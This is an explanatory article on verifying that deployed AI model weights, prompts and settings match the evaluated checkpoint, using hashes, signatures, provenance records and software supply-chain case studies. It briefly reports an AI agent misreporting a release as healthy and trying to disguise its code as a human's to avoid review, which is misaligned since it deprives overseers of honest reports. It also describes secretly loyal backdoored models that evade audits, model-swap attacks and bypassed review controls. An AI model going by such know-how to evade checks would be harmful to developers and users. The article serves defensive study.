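# Verifying that deployed model weights match the reviewed and evaluated checkpoint

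## Why the model in service may not be the model that was reviewed

A large AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. Before releasing a model, the developer saves a copy of its files at one moment (a checkpoint), tests that copy for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and decides whether to approve it. Users' requests go to servers in one or more data centres, and every server runs a copy of the approved checkpoint that someone converted, moved and configured after the tests ended. Verifying a deployed model means showing that those copies still correspond to the checkpoint that passed.

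Software distributors have used cryptographic hashes, signatures and public records to address the same problem for decades. AI developers can use most of these methods too, but the practice is new. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (November 2026), a paper on the security of AI-written software, still lists signed weights as a direction for future work. Signed weights would let a platform verify exactly which checkpoint it runs.

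### From training to the servers

Training produces many checkpoints, so the deployed model can differ from one that was reviewed even if nobody alters the approved checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published with the models in June, describes evaluations of more than one set of weights. Most used the final snapshots, but the expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons, the trials of how much the model helps people with such work, and some automated tests used an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards. Testing such a version makes sense because refusals hide what a model could do. However, Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final Mythos 5, though it expected the two to have broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities.

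When a model is approved, someone has to state which files the approval covers. If the sign-off names only the product and not a specific checkpoint, whoever runs the next step chooses the file.

Engineers often convert a checkpoint before serving it. They may quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run), split it across several chips or compile it for particular hardware. These operations write new files anyway, so the file listing would not reveal that a conversion script had also altered a few weights. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) describe a ten-step pipeline that includes importing, fine-tuning, testing, optimising, saving and deploying a model. The main threats they identify include tampering with build scripts, with the automated systems that build and ship software, and with the way those systems fetch the outside code they depend on.

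The converted copy then goes to storage in each data centre and from there into the memory of each server, which gives attackers more places to tamper with it. When a server restarts, it loads whatever file its configuration points to, so anyone who can edit that setting can swap the model without touching the approved files.

Operators can change how a running model behaves without changing its weights. When testing showed that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room to improve on child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with the problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation on that service. Part of the service's safety therefore depends on text outside the weights, and the weight files would still match the reviewed checkpoint if someone deleted that text.

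### What "the same model" has to cover

A claim that a server runs "the same model" covers only the parts it lists. The serving stack is everything around the weights that shapes an answer, and a change to any component in the table below can alter what users receive.

| Part | Role | Effect of a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | A different model, even if only a few layers differ |
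| Tokenizer and configuration | Cut text into units the model can read; set its dimensions and the layout of a conversation | The same weights misread their input, or receive extra instructions |
| Add-on adapters | Small extra matrices that adjust the main weights | New behaviour while the main files stay identical |
| Number format | Sets how many bits each weight and calculation uses | Rounding shifts some answers |
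| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | New priorities, or the trigger for a dormant behaviour |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the server picks each next word from the model's probabilities | More erratic or more uniform answers |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model | Some users get another model |
| Filters | Block or redirect requests and answers | Abilities return that the review assumed users could not reach |

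Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much the lower rows can matter. They have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is on general release. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release), and the user gets a notice.

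For one class of requests, those about building frontier language models, Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness without the user seeing it. The wording, which Anthropic has since removed from the card but Willison (2026) preserved, said the safeguards would do this by changing the prompt, using steering vectors (directions that the server adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour one way) or lightly fine-tuning the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* dates the announcement to a Tuesday and the reversal to late on the Wednesday, after an outcry among researchers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Such requests now fall back to Opus openly.

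Anthropic had at least disclosed the plan. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an undisclosed version in which a company could make a model less honest, or biased toward one government, only when a classifier fires. The company could target a single demographic group or one person, and withdraw the change quickly. Forethought suggests that developers publish a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system, alongside their existing documents on how they intend the model to behave. Outsiders could then hold a company to its spec, though the spec alone would not let them detect a breach.

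### Who would make a hidden change, and why

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. The attacker needs write access somewhere along the release path, which an employee with deployment rights already has and an intruder can get by stealing such an employee's credentials. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on model integrity and insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need.

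An AI system could also be responsible, if it had acquired goals of its own and worked inside the developer's infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models probably lack the ability to do this, and Anthropic rates the overall risk from misaligned actions by its models as "very low". But Anthropic's examples from internal use show AI agents working close to the release path. In one, Claude reported a production release as healthy without sufficiently verifying it. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

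The most serious motive for serving a different model is to gain power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* explains that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, which limits their power, and that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that limit. A chief executive could have each generation of models make the next one secretly loyal, up to and including the systems that militaries use. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest risk and calls for security that holds against senior executives. That standard is hard to meet because in most companies the people who run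 the checks report to those executives.

### Plans A, B and C

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a January research note that its author calls rough, describes how exposed developers are now by sorting companies according to three protections.

Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, audits the trained model for hidden goals, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the data tracking, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C today but cites no evidence from inside any of them.

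If the guess is right, an attacker has little reason to use data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. A poisoner has to get the examples past the filters, then hope that they have the intended effect and that the audit misses it. Banerjee and Aarne liken poisoning through public web data to "spray and pray". With a swap, the attacker fine-tunes a copy directly, checks that it behaves as planned, and installs it in place of the clean model after the audit.

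Experiments suggest that an attacker could do this fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user held extreme views and the act would favour one particular politician. They used about 60,000 synthetic conversations and small adapters. The behaviour appeared in roughly 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of matched conversations about other politicians. On ordinary chat, the models' word probabilities stayed very close to the originals', with an average divergence below 0.006 nats, where zero would mean identical. Screening the training data did pick out poisoned examples, but this defence cannot detect a swapped model, because the attacker's data never enters the company's pipeline.

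Anyone who compares a swapped model with the approved one will find that they differ. The same check cannot catch a poisoned model that passed review, because that model is the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne rank crude edits to weights below data poisoning partly because comparison with saved checkpoints reveals the damage, and they name checksums and signed checkpoints as the most promising defence against swaps. Forethought concludes that Plan C is purely a security problem, which machine-learning research cannot fix, and would give it about 5% of additional research effort, mostly to demonstrate the danger.

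Banerjee and Aarne propose three measures to protect the weights:

- **Inference integrity verification.** The developer periodically checks served models against reference hashes, ideally through a channel that hardware enforces. Training is much harder to cover, because the weights change constantly and offer no stable reference.
- **Model provenance.** The developer keeps snapshots and an audit trail of training, possibly down to the gradients, random seeds and data batches of every step. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks and needs more research.
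- **Deployment controls.** Several people must authorise a release, someone independent verifies that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and logs record who approved it, what testing took place and what behaviour they intended.

They warn that many such security measures slow engineers down, which deters companies from adopting them. Provenance requires the most new engineering of the three. The other two use existing cryptographic tools.

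### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrecognisably different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

Take a checkpoint in four blocks, B1 to B4. A Merkle tree hashes them in pairs, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to":

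- h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4)
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root R = H(h12 ‖ h34)

If an insider alters one weight in B3, h3 changes, which changes h34 and then R. An auditor who holds the approved tree sees that the root is wrong, finds h12 intact and h34 altered, and follows the altered branch down to B3. The auditor can also check B3 without reading the other three blocks, by using B3, h4 and h12 to compute h3, then h34, then the root, and comparing the result with R. The saving grows with the size of the model. For a terabyte of weights in a million blocks, checking one block takes about twenty digests, or 640 bytes, besides the block itself.

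All this assumes that the auditor got R from a trustworthy source. A talk in the AI Engineer conference series illustrates the risk with a dataset that listed image addresses but no digest for each image. Years later, some of the web domains had expired, and a researcher (apparently well-meaning) registered them as they became available. The researcher could then decide what people downloading from those domains received, even though the list had not changed. A digest from the same source would not have helped, because whoever replaced an image could also replace its digest.

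A digital signature closes that gap. For example, the head of evaluations holds a private key and uses it to sign the statement "the checkpoint with root R passed evaluation X". Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If an attacker substitutes another root, the signature no longer verifies. But an attacker who has stolen the private key can sign a new statement with another root, and that signature will verify, so security depends on protecting the key as much as on the mathematics.

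### Three questions for a check to answer

Hashing shows exactly whether the bytes are the same, but only against the right reference. If engineers quantize the four blocks above, all four digests change even though nobody has done anything wrong. The servers then need a reference digest for the quantized copy, and someone has to vouch for how that copy was made.

A tester can check whether the deployed model behaves like the reviewed one by comparing their outputs, which works across number formats and even without access to the files. The result is probabilistic, because legitimate differences in hardware and rounding also change outputs slightly. The tester can also miss rare behaviour entirely. Someone who sent ordinary chat to Lamerton and Roger's models would have had very little evidence to work with.

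Accounting for every change requires a record that leads from the approved checkpoint to the served copy and its settings, with a reason and a responsible person for each step. Fable 5 shows how different checks can give different results. Two days after its release, the same model handled requests about frontier AI development differently, and Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog. A hash of the weights would not have detected this change, but a behavioural test could have, and the changelog explained it.

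### Sameness and safety

A perfect match on all three counts shows that the model in service is the one the reviewers saw, but not that they understood it. The weights may already have contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. If so, the approved digest was computed from the backdoored weights, and every server that passes the check is running them. An insider might then need only to change the prompt because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger.

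Lamerton and Roger tried five standard ways of questioning their models from outside, and these mostly failed to detect the secret loyalty. An auditor who knew at most what kind of situation would activate the loyalty never detected it. An auditor who instead knew which politician to ask about, but not the activating situation, did best by questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which detected the loyalty 17% of the time. The models were small and had one narrow loyalty, each test used 30 responses, and Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that look inside the weights. Even so, the result counts against the guess in Forethought's January note that outside testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models.

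## Earlier cases of changes made between review and release

The best-documented changes of this kind come from ordinary software, where programmers review source code and users receive something built from it. Attackers made such changes in the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM cases. The two AI cases, both from 2025, involved no known break-in, and in one it is not clear that anyone broke a rule.

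### SolarWinds (2020)

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that many organisations, including much of the US federal government, use to manage their internal networks. Programmers write Orion as readable source code, a build server compiles it into the program that customers install, and SolarWinds signs that program.

Intruders first got into SolarWinds' network on 4 September 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). In October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code. By February 2020, the intruders had moved on to a real backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into the machine that runs the program (Krebs on Security, 2021).

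*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated, explains how the backdoor got into Orion. Malware on the build server checked every second whether an Orion build had started. When one had, the malware replaced a single source file, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It replaced the file only if it was the version the attackers expected, because a failed build would have led the developers to investigate.

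The altered code was therefore on the server only while a build was running. A developer who read the repository, or even the build server's own copy an hour later, would have found the reviewed code. SolarWinds signed the program after compiling it, so the signature was valid, but it confirmed only that the file came from SolarWinds. SolarWinds described its build process as common.

The backdoor stayed secret until December 2020, about ten months after the intruders first inserted it. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found it while investigating a break-in on its own network. SC Media reports that two customers had contacted SolarWinds earlier about problems that appear in hindsight to have been related, but the company did not make the connection.

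### XZ Utils (2024)

XZ Utils is an open-source compression library found on most Linux systems. Its maintainers keep the source code in a public repository and publish each release as an archive, which Linux distributors download and compile. Such archives normally include some generated build files that the repository lacks, so a difference between the archive and the repository was not suspicious in itself.

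A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for nearly two years and gained the right to change its code, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. The backdoor then appeared in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. In a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) showed that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the line that activated it was only in the release archive. A reviewer of the repository could have seen the test files but no code that ran them. The one visible clue was that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

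The backdoor also installed itself only under certain conditions, such as when someone built a package for a Linux distribution. Freund thought this condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates version 5.6.0 to late February and 5.6.1 to 9 March. Freund published on 29 March, so the backdoor lasted about a month, and few distributors had yet put it into anything but pre-release systems. Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident, after remote logins on a test system used too much processor time (a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3) and a memory-checking tool reported errors. Whoever wrote the backdoor had also noticed the errors and tried to work around them in 5.6.1.

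Freund considered whether someone had taken over the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. XZ is therefore the closest of these cases to tampering by an insider at an AI developer. A signature could not have helped, because the person authorized to make the release had apparently altered it.

### LiteLLM (2026)

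LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. In March they obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had already compromised, and uploaded malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python users install packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators blocked the release. The malware was discovered because a bug in it made one user's computer run out of memory, and the user traced the problem to the new package, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

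LiteLLM responded with a new release pipeline, which it said was partly meant to let users verify for themselves that a release had come from the company.

The October attack went through that pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account. In May, a configuration file containing a master key ended up in a public repository. Staff soon removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents and found an access token there for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and carried all the owner's rights. The attacker used it to collect the tokens of two engineers.

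On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source from a different repository. The review rules initially blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Publishing normally also required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement to ship bug fixes faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway, and suspect that the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the audit logs.

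LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The safeguards added after March could show that a release came from the pipeline, which was true of this version.

A comparison with the public code did show the tampering. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the hash of every file in the source package with the repository. The package matched a later commit (saved version of the code) than the one that carried its version number, except for an added setting that pulled in the malware and harmless edits to four other files. LiteLLM's legitimate releases contained the same harmless edits, so anyone who routinely compared packages with the repository would have been used to seeing differences.

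A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack less than half an hour after publication, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI blocked the package about 75 minutes later. By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a figure from the security company Wiz reported in Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). A month later, SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) described two malicious releases of Microsoft's package for building AI agents.

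The LiteLLM malware stole credentials, and there is no report that it altered anyone's model. But it also let the attacker run code on infected machines. On a machine that handled requests to a model, the attacker could have used this access to change prompts or redirect requests without changing any weight files.

Outsiders probably caught this attack much faster than the SolarWinds attack because researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI. Nobody outside a frontier developer can scan its private weights this way.

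### Grok's system prompt (2025)

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version that replies on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its "internal policies and core values", as IT-Online reported. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions.

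xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one had circumvented it. The company did not disclose who was responsible, Neowin noted. Nor did it explain how that person had such extensive access, or why nobody had noticed at first, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Users exposed the change because the answers were so plainly out of place, and Grok was back to normal after a few hours. A subtler instruction, or one that applied to only a few users, might have lasted much longer.

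xAI promised three remedies: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The extra checks are the only one of these that would prevent a change. Monitoring shortens the time that a bad prompt stays in use. Publication lets anyone read and criticise the official text, much as a public log would, but a reader cannot tell whether the servers are using it. There was also reason to doubt that a promise of better review would be enough. In February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

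Nothing in xAI's account suggests that the weights changed, so only a check that covered the prompt could have caught this. The company would also have to decide which prompt edits need a new safety review.

### Llama 4 Maverick (2025)

LMArena runs a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced by Willison, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the one people could download, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains.

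LMArena's evaluation of Llama 4 covered a model that Meta had not released. The leaderboard had no procedure for checking that an entry matched a published model. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

The mismatch lasted only days. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) found in the published data that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena changed its policies and added the released model as a separate entry, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post quoted in Tech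 Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

This correction was possible because the released weights were public. If a developer gave safety evaluators one version of a closed model and its customers another, the evaluators could not download the customers' version and test it. They could ask the developer to state the digest of the weights behind each result. A digest would identify the weights more precisely than a vague label, but a dishonest developer could still state one digest and serve different weights.

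### Rebuilding a release independently

Software developers have several defences against changes made between review and release, including reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output. Many builds are not reproducible. For example, a compiler may write the current time into the program, or the build may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Once developers have removed such variation, several parties can build the release on separate machines and compare digests.

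A second build of Orion on a clean server would have produced a different digest from the infected build. Distributors who compiled the XZ release archive twice could have got the same backdoored library both times, because the archive itself was compromised. To detect the backdoor by comparing builds, they would have had to start from the public repository. Rebuilding LiteLLM from its public code would have shown a mismatch, but so would rebuilding its legitimate releases, and a mismatch is a useful warning only if every legitimate release matches its rebuild.

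### Recording each step

Researchers at New York University led the development of in-toto, a framework for checking each step from source code to release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the digests of the files before and after it. The recipient checks that authorised people or machines signed every record, and that each step started with the files that the previous step produced.

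For a model, the records might look like this, with R the digest of the approved checkpoint and Q that of the quantized copy:

| Step | Files in | Files out | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | R | R | Evaluation team |
| Quantization | R | Q | Conversion server |
| Deployment | Q | Q | Operations team |

If someone swaps the quantized file while it is in storage, the deployment record begins with a digest other than Q, and the chain breaks. But the SolarWinds malware could have got past such records. The build server would have hashed the clean source before the malware swapped it, so the records would have shown the right input and an output that nobody had reason to doubt. To cover this case, in-toto lets the owner require two or more parties to perform the same step and report identical outputs, which works only if the step is reproducible.

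Google proposed the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard in 2021. It grades how far users can trust a build's provenance, the record of where, how and from what source a file was built.

| Build level | Requirement | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any change |
| 1 | Provenance exists | A forged or edited record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A build that interferes with other builds or steals the signing key |
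| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the key out of their reach | Malicious source code, or a compromise of the service itself |

The isolation at level 3 would make an attack like the one on SolarWinds harder, because that malware stayed on the build server between builds. None of the levels checks whether the source code is safe, so a malicious maintainer could publish a backdoor with perfect provenance.

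After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could confirm that a release came from the company and that nobody had altered it after publication. In October the attacker intervened before the build. Provenance would have helped only if it had recorded the repository that supplied the code, and if users had noticed that the attacker's copy was under "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases. According to its *Docker Image Security Guide*, a valid signature on newer container images identifies the workflow in the company's release repository that produced them. The October attacker altered that repository, so a repeat of the attack could probably still produce a valid signature.

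### Thompson's compiler

All of these defences rely on tools that someone has to trust. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984 by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, describes a compiler with two hidden features. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both hidden features to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove the features from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still contain both features. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who uses untrusted tools.

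David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code, and T an unrelated compiler:

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, C1.
2. Compile s with C1 to get another, C2.
3. Compare C2 with A, bit by bit.

C1 and A will contain different bytes because different compilers made them. But if A corresponds to its source, s, both implement s and should produce identical output when they compile it. So if A was made by compiling s with A, C2 should be identical to A. If compilation is reproducible, a difference means that A does not correspond to s. A match is reassuring only if T does not contain the same hidden features.

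A conversion script that secretly alters a few weights is similar to Thompson's compiler, because inspecting the approved checkpoint would not reveal the change. A developer can defend against such a script by having a second team write a separate converter and comparing the two outputs.

Forethought's scenario, in which models pass a secret loyalty on to their successors, also resembles Thompson's compiler, but the remedy for the compiler would not work here. If a developer retrained the successor with help from an unrelated model, the weights would differ even if both helpers were honest, so a bit-by-bit comparison could not show whether either helper had passed on a secret loyalty.

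### Applying these defences to weights

Comparing digests is enough to verify a plain copy of a checkpoint. Verifying a converted checkpoint takes more care, but engineers can often reproduce the conversion exactly. For example, they might store the four weights 0.31, −0.14, 0.07 and −0.35 as whole numbers between −7 and 7. Dividing each weight by 0.05 (the largest absolute value, 0.35, divided by 7) and rounding gives 6, −3, 1 and −7. Anyone who applies the same rule to the approved weights will get these numbers, so if the served file contains a 4 in place of the 1, something has changed it. Some methods use sample data to choose how to round, so the checker also needs the same data and software, and sometimes the same type of chip.

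Comparing the released version with the reviewed one works better for weights than for software in one respect, because a file meant to be an exact copy of a checkpoint has no legitimate reason to differ from it by even one bit. The XZ archives and LiteLLM packages differed from their repositories for legitimate reasons, which made malicious differences easier to overlook.

Training is harder to reproduce. A frontier run spreads its calculations over thousands of chips, and because computers round their results, the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the total. These differences grow over the course of training. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but they would also have to reproduce every hardware failure and restart that affected the run. A full check would cost about as much as the original training. An auditor could more realistically repeat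 a short stretch between two saved checkpoints, if the developer had kept the data and settings. In most cases, then, others can reproduce only the steps after the approved checkpoint, and the developer has to justify its trust in that checkpoint in other ways.

People can also read source code. Once Freund had found the hidden script in XZ, investigators could follow what it did and identify the login function it took over. Altered weights are only numbers, so an investigator has to work out their purpose by experimenting on the models from before and after the change. As Lamerton and Roger's audits showed, a narrow hidden behaviour can easily escape such tests. Developers may not be able to reconstruct the reason for a change later, so they need to record it when they make the change.

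## Hashing and signing the approved checkpoint

An operator can compare a server's files only with a reference that someone made earlier. The developer should make that reference before the evaluations begin, so that the test results, the approval and the servers can all point to the same files. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the files. Copy the checkpoint to storage that does not allow overwriting, give the copy a unique version name, and run every evaluation from it.
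2. Hash each file, including small ones such as the configuration and the tokenizer.
3. Build a manifest, which lists every file's path and digest.
4. Sign the manifest.
5. Keep a copy of the signed manifest where the people who can change the weights cannot change it.
6. Before a server loads the model, check that the expected person or system signed the manifest, hash the server's files again, and compare the digests with the list.

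If engineers can still write to the checkpoint directory during testing, a digest computed afterwards may belong to files that nobody tested. The evaluation software can guard against this by hashing the files it loads and including the digest in its results.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. It also supports a further signature at release. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 Google white paper, describes software that can start even earlier, signing every checkpoint during training so that an attacker cannot make an interrupted run resume from a corrupted one. The option is off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays. Early signing does not help if the machines that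 produce the weights corrupt them before they are signed, and Google (2025) says its approach assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Hashing takes most of the time needed to sign a checkpoint. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, using a machine with 128 virtual processors. They split large files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashed each chunk, and then hashed the list of digests. A one-terabyte file took 800 seconds to hash, compared with 4,151 seconds to save. The 2.3-terabyte repository of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, took about 32 minutes. Signing added roughly half a second, and verification took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. Disk speed was the limit for large files, so a faster hash function would probably not help much.

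### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard format for signed manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, introduced it in June 2025. An OMS signature is a single file with four layers, listed here from the inside out:

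- **Manifest.** This pairs the path of each file with its digest. CoSAI notes that a signer can also compute one root digest over the whole list, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value.
- **In-toto statement.** The statement puts the manifest into the format that in-toto uses for its records. It has a "subject" (the files) and a "predicate" (what the signer asserts about them).
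- **Signing envelope.** The envelope, in a format called DSSE, keeps the statement and the signature over it together.
- **Sigstore bundle.** Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. Its bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

The verifier has to know beforehand which key or identity to accept. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious model, put their own public key in the bundle, and pass verification.

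One signature covers all the files. If each file were signed separately, users could combine files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could do this on purpose, for example by pairing the current weights with an old configuration file. In Red Hat's demonstration on a small IBM model, deleting `config.json` makes verification fail even though the weights are intact.

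The signature is "detached", meaning it is in a separate file from the weights, but by default the software writes that file to the model's directory. Anyone who can write to that directory can delete the signature or replace both it and the weights with an older signed pair, so the developer needs another copy of the signature elsewhere.

### Choosing a key

OMS works with several kinds of key, and they differ mainly in what an attacker has to steal.

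| Option | What the signer must protect | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | A key file, or a hardware device containing the key | Sign any model until every verifier stops accepting the key |
| Company certificate | A key, and the company's certificate authority, which vouches for who owns each key | With the key, sign as its owner until verifiers learn that the company has revoked it; with the authority, create new signers |
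| Short-lived certificate | A sign-in account, or the identity of an automated job | Sign for as long as the access lasts |

Sigstore recommends short-lived certificates. The signer's computer creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for 10 minutes, that ties the public key to that identity, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. The computer signs the manifest and records the signature in a public log. It no longer needs the private key after that, so there is no key file for someone to steal later.

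The signing identity can also belong to an automated workflow, which suits a developer that wants only its release pipeline to sign. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) gives the expected form of this identity for GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite. The software also works with a private Sigstore installation, which a company could use to avoid revealing unreleased models, and with hardware devices that hold the signing key. An attacker who controls a computer connected to such a device could still sign with the key, even if they can't copy it.

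None of these options alone protects against the people who run the signing system. An administrator of the company's sign-in service can probably obtain a certificate in the name of its head of evaluations, and anyone who runs its certificate authority can create a new signer. Servers could require two signatures, one from the evaluation team and one from a person or organisation that the company's executives do not control. The OMS command-line tool checks one signature file at a time, so the deployment system would have to enforce the two-signature rule.

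### Adoption since version 1.0

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had developed it with OpenSSF. Version 1.1.0 added support for private Sigstore installations and hardware keys, and version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, fixed a bug. In May 2026, version 1.1.1 was still the latest release, and Sigstore's package page still classed the software as alpha.

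NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publishing it. A model changed inside the company before then would therefore still get a valid signature. The example shown there is Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. A user who verifies that copy learns that it is the one NVIDIA published, but has to trust NVIDIA that it matches what Meta trained.

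IBM says it began signing all the checkpoints it releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face when it released Granite 4.0. Its *Granite* page still advertises signatures for version 4.1, but its verification instructions describe the feature as experimental. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its own signing product list model signing as a technology preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers tried signing models automatically during upload to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Hugging Face has long offered a different method, letting publishers sign each change with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found it in use for fewer than 2% of models.

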